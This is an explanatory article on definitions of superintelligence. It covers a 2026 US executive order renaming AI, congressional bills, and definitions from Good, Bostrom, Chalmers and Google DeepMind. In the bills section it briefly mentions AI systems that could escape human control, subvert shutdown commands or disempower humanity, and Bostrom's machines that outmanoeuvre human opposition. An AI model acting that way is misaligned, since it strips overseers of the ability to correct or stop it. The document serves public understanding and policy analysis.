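# Is superintelligence already here? Definitions, the human yardstick and the evidence

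## What "super intelligence" refers to in 2026

Philosophers and computer scientists use "superintelligence" to mean an intellect far better than the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains. For most of the word's history, it referred to something hypothetical. In 2026 several well-known people, including the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the economics writer Noah Smith, said that it had arrived, and in September the US government adopted "Super Intelligence" as its official name for all artificial intelligence (AI). Others say that superintelligence does not exist yet. The disagreement may be partly about the word rather than the machines, since a person who says that super intelligence is here could be using a name for all AI, applying a technical term, or simply praising an impressive product.

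Used as a name for all AI, "Super Intelligence" covers everything from the newest chatbot to a spam filter. The technical term sets a much more demanding standard. In Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Jason Blazakis gave the usual explanation, that a superintelligent machine would think better than the most capable people in almost every field, including scientific discovery and planning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition of this kind. Praise doesn't require any such standard. President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the technology is "actually amazing" without naming a task, a person to compare it with or a score. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, pointed out that the word already referred to intelligence beyond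 human capabilities. She could not establish whether Trump meant to invoke that idea, and the White House did not immediately answer her question.

Spelling helps a little to show which meaning is intended, though only in writing. Researchers mostly write "superintelligence" as one word, while the government writes "Super Intelligence" as two capitalized words.

### The basic vocabulary

A narrow system does one task or a small family of tasks. A chess engine, for example, only plays chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Authors differ over which humans and which tasks they mean, so one can call a system AGI while another says it isn't.

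"Superhuman" means better than every human at a stated task, but not necessarily at others. The best chess engines, for example, are superhuman at chess but cannot write a letter. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, so a model loses that status as better ones appear. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred mathematics problems with known answers.

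Superintelligence in the technical sense requires both the breadth of AGI and ability far beyond that of the best people. A record score on one benchmark is therefore not enough to establish it, however far it exceeds any human score. Neither is AGI, since a machine could match people across the board without surpassing the best of them at anything.

### Executive Order 14434

In the days before his UN speech, Trump asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to vote on a replacement for "AI". Walker reports that "superior intelligence" won at least one of the polls. The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?* lists "supreme" as another candidate. At the UN Trump chose "super", which became the government's name, complaining that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". A day later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, used the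 new name before the UN Security Council, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*.

On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order, which the White House published that day as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The Federal Register, the government's official journal, printed it on 2 October as Executive Order 14434. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* includes all four sections of the order.

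In Section 1, Trump justifies the new terms by recalling that American scientists named the field of artificial intelligence seventy years ago and arguing that present technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" then. He says today's frontier systems go well beyond imitating or automating separate parts of human intelligence. They amplify human ingenuity and open up new kinds of creativity in science, medicine and most other fields. He argues that as they improve, they "increasingly represent not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". As a matter of policy, the executive branch will therefore use the new terms as far as the law permits and "will not acknowledge" the old ones "in any applicable setting".

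Section 2 requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not statutes. They do not have to change existing regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or other historical documents.

Section 3 of the order defines "Super Intelligence" as the technologies and systems that count as "artificial intelligence" under section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code, until Congress or a later presidential action replaces that definition. It also gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one. Section 4 includes the usual provision that nobody can use the order to enforce a right in court. The law firm Arnold & Porter advised clients in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes no statute, puts no obligation on private parties and carries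 no penalty.

Trump's argument in section 1 does not match the definition in section 3. The argument is about frontier systems, a small and changing group of models, while the definition covers every AI system. Even for frontier systems, the argument does not amount to the technical claim that they surpass the best human minds. It compares them with what people expected of AI seventy years ago, and a machine could far exceed the hopes of the 1950s while remaining worse than a competent professional at much of a professional's work.

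### The definition applied to a spam filter and a route planner

The borrowed definition comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives" and can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Such a system uses inputs from machines and people to perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options.

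An ordinary spam filter meets every part of this definition. People set its objective, which is to keep junk out of the inbox. Its inputs are messages and the labels users have given them, junk or not junk. From these it automatically builds a model, in the simplest case a table of how often each word appears in junk and in ordinary mail. Suppose half of all mail is junk, and the word "lottery" appears in 20 per cent of junk messages and 1 per cent of the others. The probability that a new message containing the word is junk is then 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95 per cent. The filter moves the message to another folder, which is a decision influencing a virtual environment.

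A route planner qualifies in much the same way. The driver sets the objective by entering a destination. The program takes in a road map and live traffic speeds, models the road network with an estimated travel time for each stretch, predicts an arrival time and recommends a route. When the driver follows the recommendation, the program has influenced a real environment. A lawyer might dispute whether a planner with only a fixed map qualifies, since it is doubtful that such a program perceives anything, but there is little room for that argument when the program uses live traffic data.

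Neither program is close to superintelligence in the technical sense. The route planner is arguably superhuman at its one task, because nobody can compare thousands of routes across a city in a second. The filter is faster than a careful reader but isn't necessarily more accurate. This doesn't matter under the order, because its definition sets no minimum level of performance, so a filter that lets half the junk through is "Super Intelligence" just as much as one that stops nearly all of it.

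In the government's vocabulary, "Super Intelligence is here" is true by definition. It was already true, under the older name, the day before Trump signed the order, and no benchmark result could make it false. Someone who denies that superintelligence has arrived doesn't contradict the order, because the order makes no claim about ability on this point. *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, an analysis by lawyers on Mondaq, similarly concludes that the terminology has changed but not the range of technologies that federal law covers.

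### The proposal for a statutory definition

This could change if Congress adopted a definition that addressed ability. Section 3 required Kratsios to send the president draft legislation for a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" that "reflects the capabilities described in section 1". He also had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or supersede the statutory definition of artificial intelligence, propose matching amendments to other statutes, and recommend any further action by the president.

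The 60-day deadline was 28 November 2026. No report that Kratsios had delivered the proposal appeared in the days after. Arnold & Porter note that the order does not specify whether the proposal will be public, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that he missed the deadline.

A stricter definition would be hard to draft. Section 1 describes capabilities in terms such as amplifying ingenuity and unlocking creativity, which a court could not use to distinguish one system from another. A real threshold would need a group of people to measure the machine against, a range of tasks and a margin, and section 1 specifies none of these. Arnold & Porter warn that a broader or narrower definition could also change which products fall under laws that rely on the present one. A definition strict enough to exclude spam filters might, if it replaced the present one everywhere, remove many ordinary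 systems from the reach of those laws. Keeping the present definition would leave Congress with two meanings of the term, since the legislators behind bills to ban superintelligence do not have spam filters in mind.

### Compliance and the threat of a mandate

Agencies began to comply within weeks, but unevenly. The White House page with its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order still had "Lead the World in AI" and "AI.Gov" in its menu. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body for technical standards, posted a notice that it was updating its communications. The State Department went further in October. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that a cable to staff extended the new wording to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but left legal language and historical records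 unchanged.

The most detailed case is NASA, whose internal schedule Space.com obtained and described in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. NASA planned to change its websites, publications, office titles and parts of its digital infrastructure in four phases running into December. One technical update was "a breaking change", meaning that it would disrupt existing software connections. Staff had to use the new term at once in new presentations, exhibits and media interviews. The technologies stayed the same, and the article points out that NASA can relabel whatever it already classed as AI without showing any new capability.

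New institutions have also adopted the name. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Trump and the leaders of six technology companies had already signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord uses the new name in its title, but to single out the powerful systems it refers to companies "training and deploying frontier models". The new name is too broad to make that distinction because it also covers spam filters.

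For readers of federal documents, the change in terminology mostly affects which words to search for. The National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* advises companies that a document that doesn't mention artificial intelligence may be using "super intelligence" instead.

Trump's statements have gone beyond the order. On 8 October he wrote on Truth Social that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", but he named no penalty. On 28 November, the deadline for the statutory proposal, he attacked the Fox News host Shannon Bream for saying "artificial" on air. Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'* quotes the post, in which he said that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory".

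The SEC regulates securities markets and the companies that sell shares on them, so it is unlikely to have authority over what a television host says. *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried in The Straits Times, describes what the agency could do to publicly traded companies. The SEC could issue staff guidance, or its staff could look for the term in corporate filings and ask companies why they had not used it. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking with an analysis of costs and benefits, and companies could challenge it under the First Amendment as compelled speech. The president had announced the mandate, but no rule had been published at that point, and neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details.

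Much of the reaction was about free speech. Billy Binion, a reporter for Reason magazine, compared the demand to the language policing that critics accuse progressives of, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*. Whether a government may prescribe a word is a separate question from whether the word is accurate.

### The dispute over the name's accuracy

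The White House argues that "Super Intelligence" is the more accurate name. In its fact sheet, quoted by MeriTalk, it wrote that the term "conveys the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today", whereas "Artificial Intelligence" implies mere imitation or automation of human intelligence. "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial," Trump said on the morning of the order. "It's very powerful."

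Trump's argument depends on "artificial" meaning "fake". The word also means "made by people", as in an artificial lake, which holds real water, and in that sense it fits the technology however powerful it becomes. Even if the objection succeeded, it would justify only dropping "artificial", not adding "super". The fact sheet's claim about ability concerns what the systems contribute to human work, which does not amount to saying that they surpass the best people in nearly every field.

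Pedro Domingos, a professor of computer science at the University of Washington, told the broadcaster DW that developers have "every interest in calling it super, hyper, superior and whatnot intelligence", and called the name "just marketing". The Week also quotes Simon Coghlan, a lecturer in digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, who told the BBC that the term "exaggerates the current capacities of AI" and doubted that the public would adopt it. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, an explainer for Defense One, described the president as rebranding AI with "an existing term of art" that distinguishes future systems from today's weaker ones.

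Some evidence supports Domingos's reading of the name as marketing. Bloomberg, too, described the order as part of an effort to repair the technology's poor public image, and the Hindustan Times cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. The polls on Truth Social also support this reading, because Trump was ready to consider "supreme" and "superior", which have no technical meaning in the field. But a name chosen for marketing can still be accurate, so Domingos's objection doesn't settle whether this one is. Coghlan's and Croxton's objection does concern accuracy. It assumes that listeners will hear "super intelligence" in its technical sense and that current systems fall short of that sense. The first assumption is plausible for anyone who knows the older word.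 The second is a claim about what the machines can do, and the order can't be used to test it because even a spam filter meets its definition.

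## Definitions that compare a machine with human minds

Whether current systems fall short of superintelligence depends on which technical definition one uses. Mathematicians, philosophers, executives and legislators have written at least a dozen since the 1960s. Most compare the machine with people, but they differ on which people it must outperform, in how many fields, by how much and under what rules. Two people can therefore agree about every test result for a system and still disagree over whether it is superintelligent.

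### The four settings

Each of these definitions has four parts, some of which its writer may leave vague. The comparator is the person or group the machine has to beat, such as a typical adult, a typical professional, the best individual in a field, a team of specialists or all of humanity. Breadth is the share of cognitive domains in which the machine has to be better, and margin is how much better it has to be. The conditions are the time, tools, money and outside help each side may use.

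Suppose a definition covers a list of domains, and in domain *i* the machine scores *m*ᵢ and the comparator scores *h*ᵢ. The machine meets the definition if *m*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ is at least the margin *δ* in at least a share *b* of the domains, where *b* is the breadth. The test conditions determine how testers obtain both scores.

Real definitions are less tidy, partly because measuring a margin requires a scale. Chess has the Elo system, which rates players by their results. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score on average 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Nobody has a similar scale for wisdom or social skill, so what counts as "much smarter" in those fields remains a matter of judgement.

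Other parts of a definition are just as easy to leave unspecified. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion guide, lists several puzzles about the phrase "human-level". If machines replaced almost everyone at work because they were cheap, but often did a worse job, would they be at human level? Does the phrase cover anything a person can be paid for, or only mental tasks? Does it include daydreaming? If the test is replacing most people in their jobs, farm machinery passed it long ago, because almost everyone used to work in farming.

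### A calculator and a chess engine

A pocket calculator multiplies two ten-digit numbers in a fraction of a second. No person can do that unaided, and neither can a roomful of mathematicians with pencils, so the calculator far outperforms even the most demanding comparator. A person with a calculator can match it, but under the ordinary rule that people work by hand, the machine is superhuman at arithmetic.

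In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match, a narrow margin over the best individual. Chess engines that run on a phone can now beat any human player by a wide margin.

A definition of superintelligence has to require breadth. Otherwise, superintelligence would have arrived with the calculator, or with the chess engine at the latest, and people can't mean that by the word, because each of those machines does only one kind of task. Bostrom wrote in his 2014 book that the chess program Deep Fritz is not a superintelligence because it is only smart at chess.

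A machine could achieve breadth by combining a thousand narrow programs, each built for a different task. Whether it would qualify depends on whether the definition also requires it to learn tasks that nobody prepared it for, and most definitions don't specify this.

### From Good to Chalmers

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the earliest of the well-known definitions in 1965. He called a machine "ultraintelligent" if it "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine must therefore do every intellectual activity far better than the person who is best at it, and Good set no other conditions.

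Good included every intellectual activity in his definition because designing machines is one of them. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines, which could design better ones still, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. But a machine that far surpassed people at designing machines and was mediocre at everything else could start the same process, even though his definition would exclude it.

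Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, was much less exact. In a 1993 essay he predicted that people would have the means to create "superhuman intelligence" within thirty years. He meant entities with greater than human intelligence, and thought that large networks or biologically enhanced people might qualify as well as computers. He applied "superhuman" to a whole mind rather than to a single task. His phrase leaves all four settings open. This barely weakens his main argument, that such minds would change the world in ways people cannot foresee, but it makes his prediction hard to judge.

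Bostrom's 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a machine that excelled only at written examinations would not qualify. The comparison is again with the best individual humans, though Bostrom put no number on "much smarter". He also excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he did not count them as intellects, and they are worse than a single brain at some things, such as holding a conversation.

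Bostrom kept the reference to brains for at least a decade. His short essay in Edge's 2009 collection *What Will Change Everything?* describes a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains", this time in every significant cognitive domain. His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, contains the definition that people now quote most often, which is any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

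The change from brains to performance makes the definition easier to apply, because a tester can compare results without knowing how a brain works. But the change also removed the word "best", so read literally, "humans" could mean typical humans, who are much easier to surpass. Bostrom probably didn't intend that, since much of the book concerns machines that could outmanoeuvre all human opposition, including the best strategists. "Of interest" is also vague, because he did not state whose interests count.

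In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one far beyond that. He suggested that AI++ should be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

Chalmers's levels rank whole minds on one scale, so they don't measure breadth separately. He knew that a single scale of intelligence is open to dispute, and he also stated his argument in terms of particular cognitive capacities. His comparison with a mouse conveys how large a gap he had in mind, but nobody can measure that gap, because no test scores a mouse and a physicist on the same scale.

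His comparator, the most intelligent human, is also a single person, whereas Good's definition requires a machine to surpass the best person in every intellectual field. The most intelligent human is not the best in the world at mathematics, negotiation and translation all at once, so a machine might be more intelligent overall than anybody alive and still lose to a different specialist in each of many fields. That machine would be AI+ but not ultraintelligent in Good's sense.

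### The 2025 statement and Zuckerberg's wording

By 2025 the word "superintelligence" had spread from philosophy to campaigns and company strategy. That October the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

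This definition is nearly total in breadth and requires a substantial margin, much like the one in Bostrom's book. "All humans" makes the comparison demanding again, but the phrase can be read in two ways. The machine might have to outperform each human individually, or all humans working together. A machine that beats every physicist but loses to a large physics laboratory could qualify only under the first reading. The difference may matter little to a campaign whose supporters want to stop development well before either point, but if somebody has to enforce a prohibition, it could determine when the prohibition applies.

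Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, told investors in July 2025 that his company defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. A machine would fail this definition if people remained ahead in even one domain, though its lead in each domain could be tiny. Zuckerberg did not specify whether "human intelligence" means that of a typical person, the best person or humanity as a whole, and he set no conditions. He also said that superintelligence was now in sight, and how bold that forecast is depends a good deal on whose intelligence he meant.

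### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to replace phrases like these with a grid that classifies systems by performance and generality. The rows give the level of performance, mostly as a percentile of adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for instance, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The two columns separate narrow systems, which are built for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

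| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples given in 2023 | General examples given in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Human workers coordinated through a website |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
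| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

In the grid, the calculator is at level 0, as software that isn't AI, and the chess engine Stockfish is at level 5 in the narrow column. Neither can become a superintelligence by getting better at its task, because Morris and colleagues reserve the term "artificial superintelligence" for level 5 in the general column. A system is rated at a given level in that column if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, and it may be stronger or weaker on the rest.

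If a million people have a skill, a system at the 99th percentile can still be worse than 10,000 of them, so the step from Virtuoso to Superhuman is large. A percentile also gives only a rank, so a system would reach level 5 even if it were only slightly better than everyone. Good's and Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence both require a larger margin.

### The definition in *From AGI to ASI*

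Three years later, another group at Google DeepMind chose a far harder test for superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), first published in June 2026 and since revised, uses AGI for a system roughly as intelligent as one median human, which it equates with the Competent level in the older grid. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large groups of human experts in virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The report explicitly excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each excels in a single domain.

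They are also unusual in setting conditions. As an illustration, they imagine well-coordinated groups of experts, each tens of thousands strong, which the system would have to beat reliably. Each group would work on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and the educational and cultural resources available in 2010. The system would also have to do the same work faster, say by a factor of ten or more. A group of 20,000 would put in 200,000 person-years, and the machine would have at most one year to produce something better.

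The 2010 cut-off addresses a problem that the other definitions ignore. People become more capable as their tools improve, so a test against people with the latest tools keeps getting harder. In the extreme case, people could pass any test by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues judge that their imaginary experts could not build one within ten years, starting from 2010. Actual progress over that decade offers some support for this, since it ended with GPT-3, a language model far weaker than today's. However, researchers in the field had many competing aims, and a perfectly coordinated group might have got further.

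A "collective" here means the best that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve, whether through its best individual or through a team of ideal size. Larger groups do not always think better. In 1999 Kasparov won a chess game against tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. Under this definition, such a crowd could let its strongest member play.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition without the fixed date, under which a system would count as ASI if it did virtually as well alone as it did together with a large group of people. In chess, for some years after Deep Blue's victory, a strong player using an engine could beat an engine playing alone. An engine meets this definition for chess once people's advice no longer improves its play. They decided against the definition because it could be considerably harder to meet, since people may be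 able to use AI to extend their own abilities for a long time, and because readers could wrongly conclude that people would be useless. Somebody would still have to direct the system towards results that people want.

No one could carry out the main test literally. For virtually every kind of task, it would require tens of thousands of experts to work for ten years after somehow forgetting everything invented since 2010. Evaluators would have to estimate what such a group might have done, perhaps from the record of problems that whole research fields had already worked on for a decade. The report offers the test as an illustration and deliberately leaves the threshold rough, because it treats intelligence as a continuum with no natural boundary at the human level.

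Its high bar leaves a wide gap between AGI and ASI. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system at human-expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no higher, would arguably be a form of superintelligence between the two. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building superintelligence, would call a similar system only "full" AGI, meaning one that autonomously performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. It reserves "superintelligence" for systems capable of feats that no human "or even collection of humans" can perform. Its bare minimum is many AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating superbly.

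### Definitions in US bills

Legislators need a definition that a court can apply. The definitions in the bills before Congress are looser than most of those philosophers use. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, according to Captain Compliance's *Congress's AI Evaluation Act*. The bill, S. 2938, would set up federal testing of the most powerful systems. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* puts the penalty for violations at $1 million a day or more.

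The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that has, or could easily be modified to have, all of three characteristics: it can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and it may be able to change its own functions in ways that could escape human control. Only the second compares the machine with people, and it requires the system only to match an unspecified "human" in most domains or tasks. By itself, that criterion describes AGI. The requirements about autonomy and self-modification make the definition narrower, but they concern what the system might do and don't raise the level of intelligence required.

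The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes further and would prohibit such systems altogether. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 23 September 2026, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The day before, Trump had told the UN that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", in the speech that announced the new name for AI. Casar objected to the remark in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Unlike Trump, he was using the word to mean a particular kind of system.

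The sponsors' press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines artificial superintelligence in two alternative ways. An AI qualifies if it "exceeds human cognitive performance" in most domains, or if it is capable enough to destroy humanity or take away its power, for example by bringing down the federal government. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's own text in similar terms, with "most domains or tasks" in the first part and an ability to "plan and carry out" humanity's destruction or disempowerment in the second.

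The first part compares the machine with humans, and any margin of superiority is enough. "Most" would ordinarily mean more than half, which is much less than the "virtually all" of Bostrom's book. The sponsors' wording does not specify which humans. The bill would cover far more machines if the comparison is with typical people than if it is with the best in each field. The phrase "domains or tasks" is also ambiguous. Medicine is one domain but contains thousands of tasks, so a system could be ahead on most tasks while trailing in most domains.

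The second part of the definition does not require a system to surpass human minds. A system that could only plan a catastrophic attack might meet it. Such a system would usually be called narrow, and no philosopher quoted so far would call it superintelligent. The sponsors have good reason to want to ban it anyway, but the definition gives the same name to very capable systems and very dangerous ones, which are different things.

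An earlier version, which Sanders and Casar summarised on 3 September in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader still. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that people could easily modify to do so. That ban would have included AGI, which by definition matches people across most tasks. An announcement from Sanders's office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, instead referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence" or could overthrow governments, and added systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting commands to shut down. By 23 September the sponsors had dropped "match" from their description and replaced "a broad range" with "most", which moved the ban some way from AGI towards superintelligence.

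News reports can omit such details. The Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), gives the first part of the bill's definition as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", without mentioning breadth. That phrase alone could cover a calculator, which exceeds human ability at arithmetic.

The vagueness would matter more if the bill became law, because individuals who broke it could face up to 20 years in prison. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. The bill's separate pause on advanced AI avoids this problem because, as Stan reports, it would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. An inspector could estimate that number from a company's computing records without comparing the system with people. The Los Angeles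 Times considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

### The definitions applied to an invented system

A hypothetical example shows how much these definitions differ. Testers compare an imaginary system with people in ten domains: mathematics, programming, translation, legal research, medical diagnosis, essay writing, teaching, negotiation, the design of experiments, and running a project for a year. The system beats the typical professional in every domain except the last. It beats the best individual in the first four, and the best team only in translation. All its wins are by a comfortable margin, so the size of the margin doesn't determine whether it meets a definition.

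| Definition | Comparator | Breadth | Margin | Conditions | Is the system superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Best individual in each activity | All intellectual activities | Far | None stated | No, 4 of 10 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Humans, unspecified | Not stated | Any | None stated | No clear verdict |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Best human brains | Practically every field | Much | None stated | No, 4 of 10 |
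| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans, unspecified | Virtually all domains of interest | Great | None stated | No against the best; arguably yes against typical professionals, 9 of 10 |
| Chalmers, AI+ | The most intelligent human | One overall scale | Any | None stated | Not a superintelligence in his terms, but possibly AI+ |
| Chalmers, AI++ | The most intelligent human | One overall scale | As human to mouse | None stated | No |
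| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | All humans, singly or together | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significant | None stated | No, 4 of 10 or 1 of 10 |
| Zuckerberg, 2025 | Human intelligence, unspecified | Every way | Any | None stated | No, it loses one domain even to typical professionals |
| *Levels of AGI*, level 5 general | All humans | Most cognitive tasks | Any | None stated | No, 4 of 10 |
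| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all tasks | Reliably better and about 10 times faster | Ten years, 2010 technology | No, at most 1 of 10 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Human, unspecified | Most domains or tasks | None, matching is enough | None stated | Possibly, if it also has the autonomy and self-modification described |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Human, unspecified | Most domains | Any | None stated | Yes against typical professionals, 9 of 10; no against the best, 4 of 10 |

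The system falls far short of most of the philosophers' definitions, but building it might be a crime under the Sanders–Casar bill. That depends on whether "human" in the bill means a typical human or the best human, which the sponsors did not specify. Under the 2023 levels, the system would be a Competent AGI because it does better than the typical skilled adult on nine tasks in ten.

AI+ is the oddest case, because a machine could outscore every living person overall and still lose to the best individual in six of the ten domains. Someone who is the world's best negotiator but falls below professional standard in the other nine domains would beat the system at negotiation. She would lose to it in at least eight domains, the four it does best and the four others in which it outperforms a typical professional. No other specialist of this kind would do better. A polymath would, and whether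 the system counted as AI+ would then depend on how Chalmers's single scale combined the ten scores.

The table's count also depends on how the domains are divided. If mathematics were split into algebra, geometry, analysis and number theory, and the system beat the best individual in all four, the same machine would beat the best individual in 7 domains out of 13, or 54 per cent. That is "most", so the ban would cover the machine even on the reading that favours its builder. Grouping domains together could lower the figure. Unless a statute lists the domains, the prosecution and the defence could each propose their own list.

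## Superior by speed, by numbers or by quality of thought

Most of the definitions above count a machine as superintelligent if it beats the best humans in enough fields, whether it does so by thinking faster, combining the work of many minds or having better ideas. Bostrom separates these three ways of exceeding a human mind in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence*. The distinction matters because calculators have long been faster than people at some tasks, and companies have long done things that no individual could.

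### Bostrom's three forms

*Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence*.

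*Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's 2014 guide to the chapter for an online reading group, compares the differences to baking. A better baker might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones. Some tasks favour one kind of improvement. In Grace's example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one.

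Bostrom calls the tasks that each form of superintelligence can do by itself its direct reach. He argues that all three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. A fast mind could spend centuries of its own time designing a cleverer one, a large collective could divide up the same research, and a cleverer mind could design faster hardware or copy itself. The argument only applies above some minimum level of intelligence, since chimpanzees would not design a computer however many there were and however fast they thought. Human-level minds are probably above that level, because people already build machines that outperform them at some tasks. But creating the other forms could take a long time, and a definition has to classify a system by what it can do now.

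### A mind that runs 10,000 times faster

A program that thought exactly as a competent scientist does, but 10,000 times faster, would do a little over 27 years of thinking in one day. According to Grace's summary, electronic components run at ten million times the speed of neurons, so a factor of 10,000 is not extravagant. But fast components don't guarantee a fast mind, because a program may need many more steps than a brain for each thought.

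Mathematics would benefit most. Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A mind with his talent and knowledge, running at this speed, would do as much thinking in about six hours. Writing software and reading case law would also go much faster.

Other work would involve a lot of waiting. If a colleague took ten minutes to answer a question, the wait would feel like ten weeks. Waiting a week for a cell culture to grow would feel like 192 years. Bostrom suggested that such a mind might cope partly by being very small, or by living in a virtual world. A virtual world helps only with questions that can be studied by simulation, and somebody has to learn enough about real cells to simulate them reliably.

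If a fraction *w* of a project's time is spent waiting and the rest thinking, a mind that thinks *s* times faster finishes the project 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*) times faster. Suppose a drug project takes ten years, eight of thought and two of trials. At 10,000 times human speed, the eight years shrink to seven hours, but the trials still take two years, so the project is only about five times faster. Thinking a million times faster would barely improve on that. The mind could shorten the wait by choosing better experiments, but not by thinking alone.

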